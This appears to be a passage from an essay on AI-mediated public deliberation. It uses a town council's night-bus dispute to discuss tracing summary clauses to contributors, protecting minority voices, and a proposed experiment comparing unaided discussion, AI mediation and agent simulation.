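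The system can also rewrite a clause without using one person's contribution. If the clause comes out the same, her words probably had no effect on it, even if it resembles them. This tests fairly directly whether the machine used what she said, though the council might still ignore it.

A right to contest the draft does little for people who have no time to use it. Zaghouani suggests allowing each person three challenges per round, and members of underrepresented groups up to about five, but a cleaner coming off a night shift may not make any. Few Habermolt users corrected their agents. Zaghouani acknowledges that people with more time and digital skill may dominate the challenges too, and has not yet tested the design. The council would do better to have somebody read the relevant lines to each cleaner and ask whether they match what the cleaner meant.

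Tracing each clause to its sources also risks showing the manager who complained. A cleaner should be able to see which clauses drew on her words without the manager learning that the words were hers.

The council could also publish people's own words, with their permission, beside the summary. If the summary labelled the cleaners' comment about the waiting bus driver "customer service", a councillor could still find their point about safety in the original. Hardly anyone will read ten thousand contributions, so each line of the summary should link to two or three of the originals it is based on.

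None of these measures helps people work out what they have in common, as the women who met with Carmita Wood did. Zaghouani's software groups people by what they have already written. Separate sessions would let the cleaners compare experiences before anyone summarised them. The proportional rule would also be more useful in these sessions, because in a meeting of ten people with a list of five statements, two cleaners who preferred the taxi would have a claim to one of them. The cleaners' conclusions would still need a guaranteed place on the main agenda, or the council could treat the session as a substitute for listening to them.

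### A comparative test

The town can find out whether any of this works without knowing what a perfect discussion would produce. Sahlgren cites a proposal by Lee and Floridi to judge an algorithm against the decision process it would replace. Similarly, the town could compare three procedures on the question of the night bus: unaided discussion, AI-mediated discussion and simulation.

It would first interview everybody privately about what they most wanted the council to know. It would then assign people at random to groups that talk without help or groups that use an AI mediator. For the simulation, it would build agents from the same interviews, so that people could compare what their agents said with what they had told the interviewer. The town could compare the three on these measures:

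| Measure | How to record it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Each person's share of the words, and when she first speaks | In the simulation no person speaks, so an agent's words should not count as hers |
| Uptake | A week later, homeowners and officials who took part or read the result explain the cleaners' reasons, and the cleaners mark the explanations | Somebody may remember a reason and give it no weight |
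| Minority content | The share of points from the cleaners' interviews that survive in the final text in a form they accept | Some points occur to people only during discussion |

To deal with the last problem, the town should also count true and relevant points that nobody raised in an interview, like the reason for the idling engine at the second bus hearing. Agents might also produce new points, but somebody would have to check that the agents had not made them up.

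Changes of opinion are a poor measure of successful deliberation. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues note that a person who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the AI. Enríquez and colleagues want standard benchmarks of deliberative quality. They suggest the Deliberative Reason Index as one component, even though identical agents score perfectly on it.

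People, rather than language models, should judge the results of AI-supported deliberation. Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict how satisfied people would be with their lists, and found that two ways of asking for these predictions gave only weakly correlated results. Zaghouani also advises against using language models to judge whether a text represents people fairly.

Zaghouani proposes a similar experiment with five conditions: human facilitation, AI mediation, the full design and two reduced versions of it. With 150 people in each condition, it would cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000. But if cleaners made up a tenth of the participants, each condition would have only 15 of them, probably too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The town should therefore recruit many more cleaners than their share of the population and report their results separately.

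If AI mediation did better than unaided discussion on every measure, the town would have a good reason to use it, even if it was far from ideal. If it preserved more of the cleaners' points but left homeowners less able to explain them, people would have to argue about which mattered more. The council should also say beforehand what result would make it stop using the system, because otherwise it would be treating AI mediation as a settled ideal instead of testing it.
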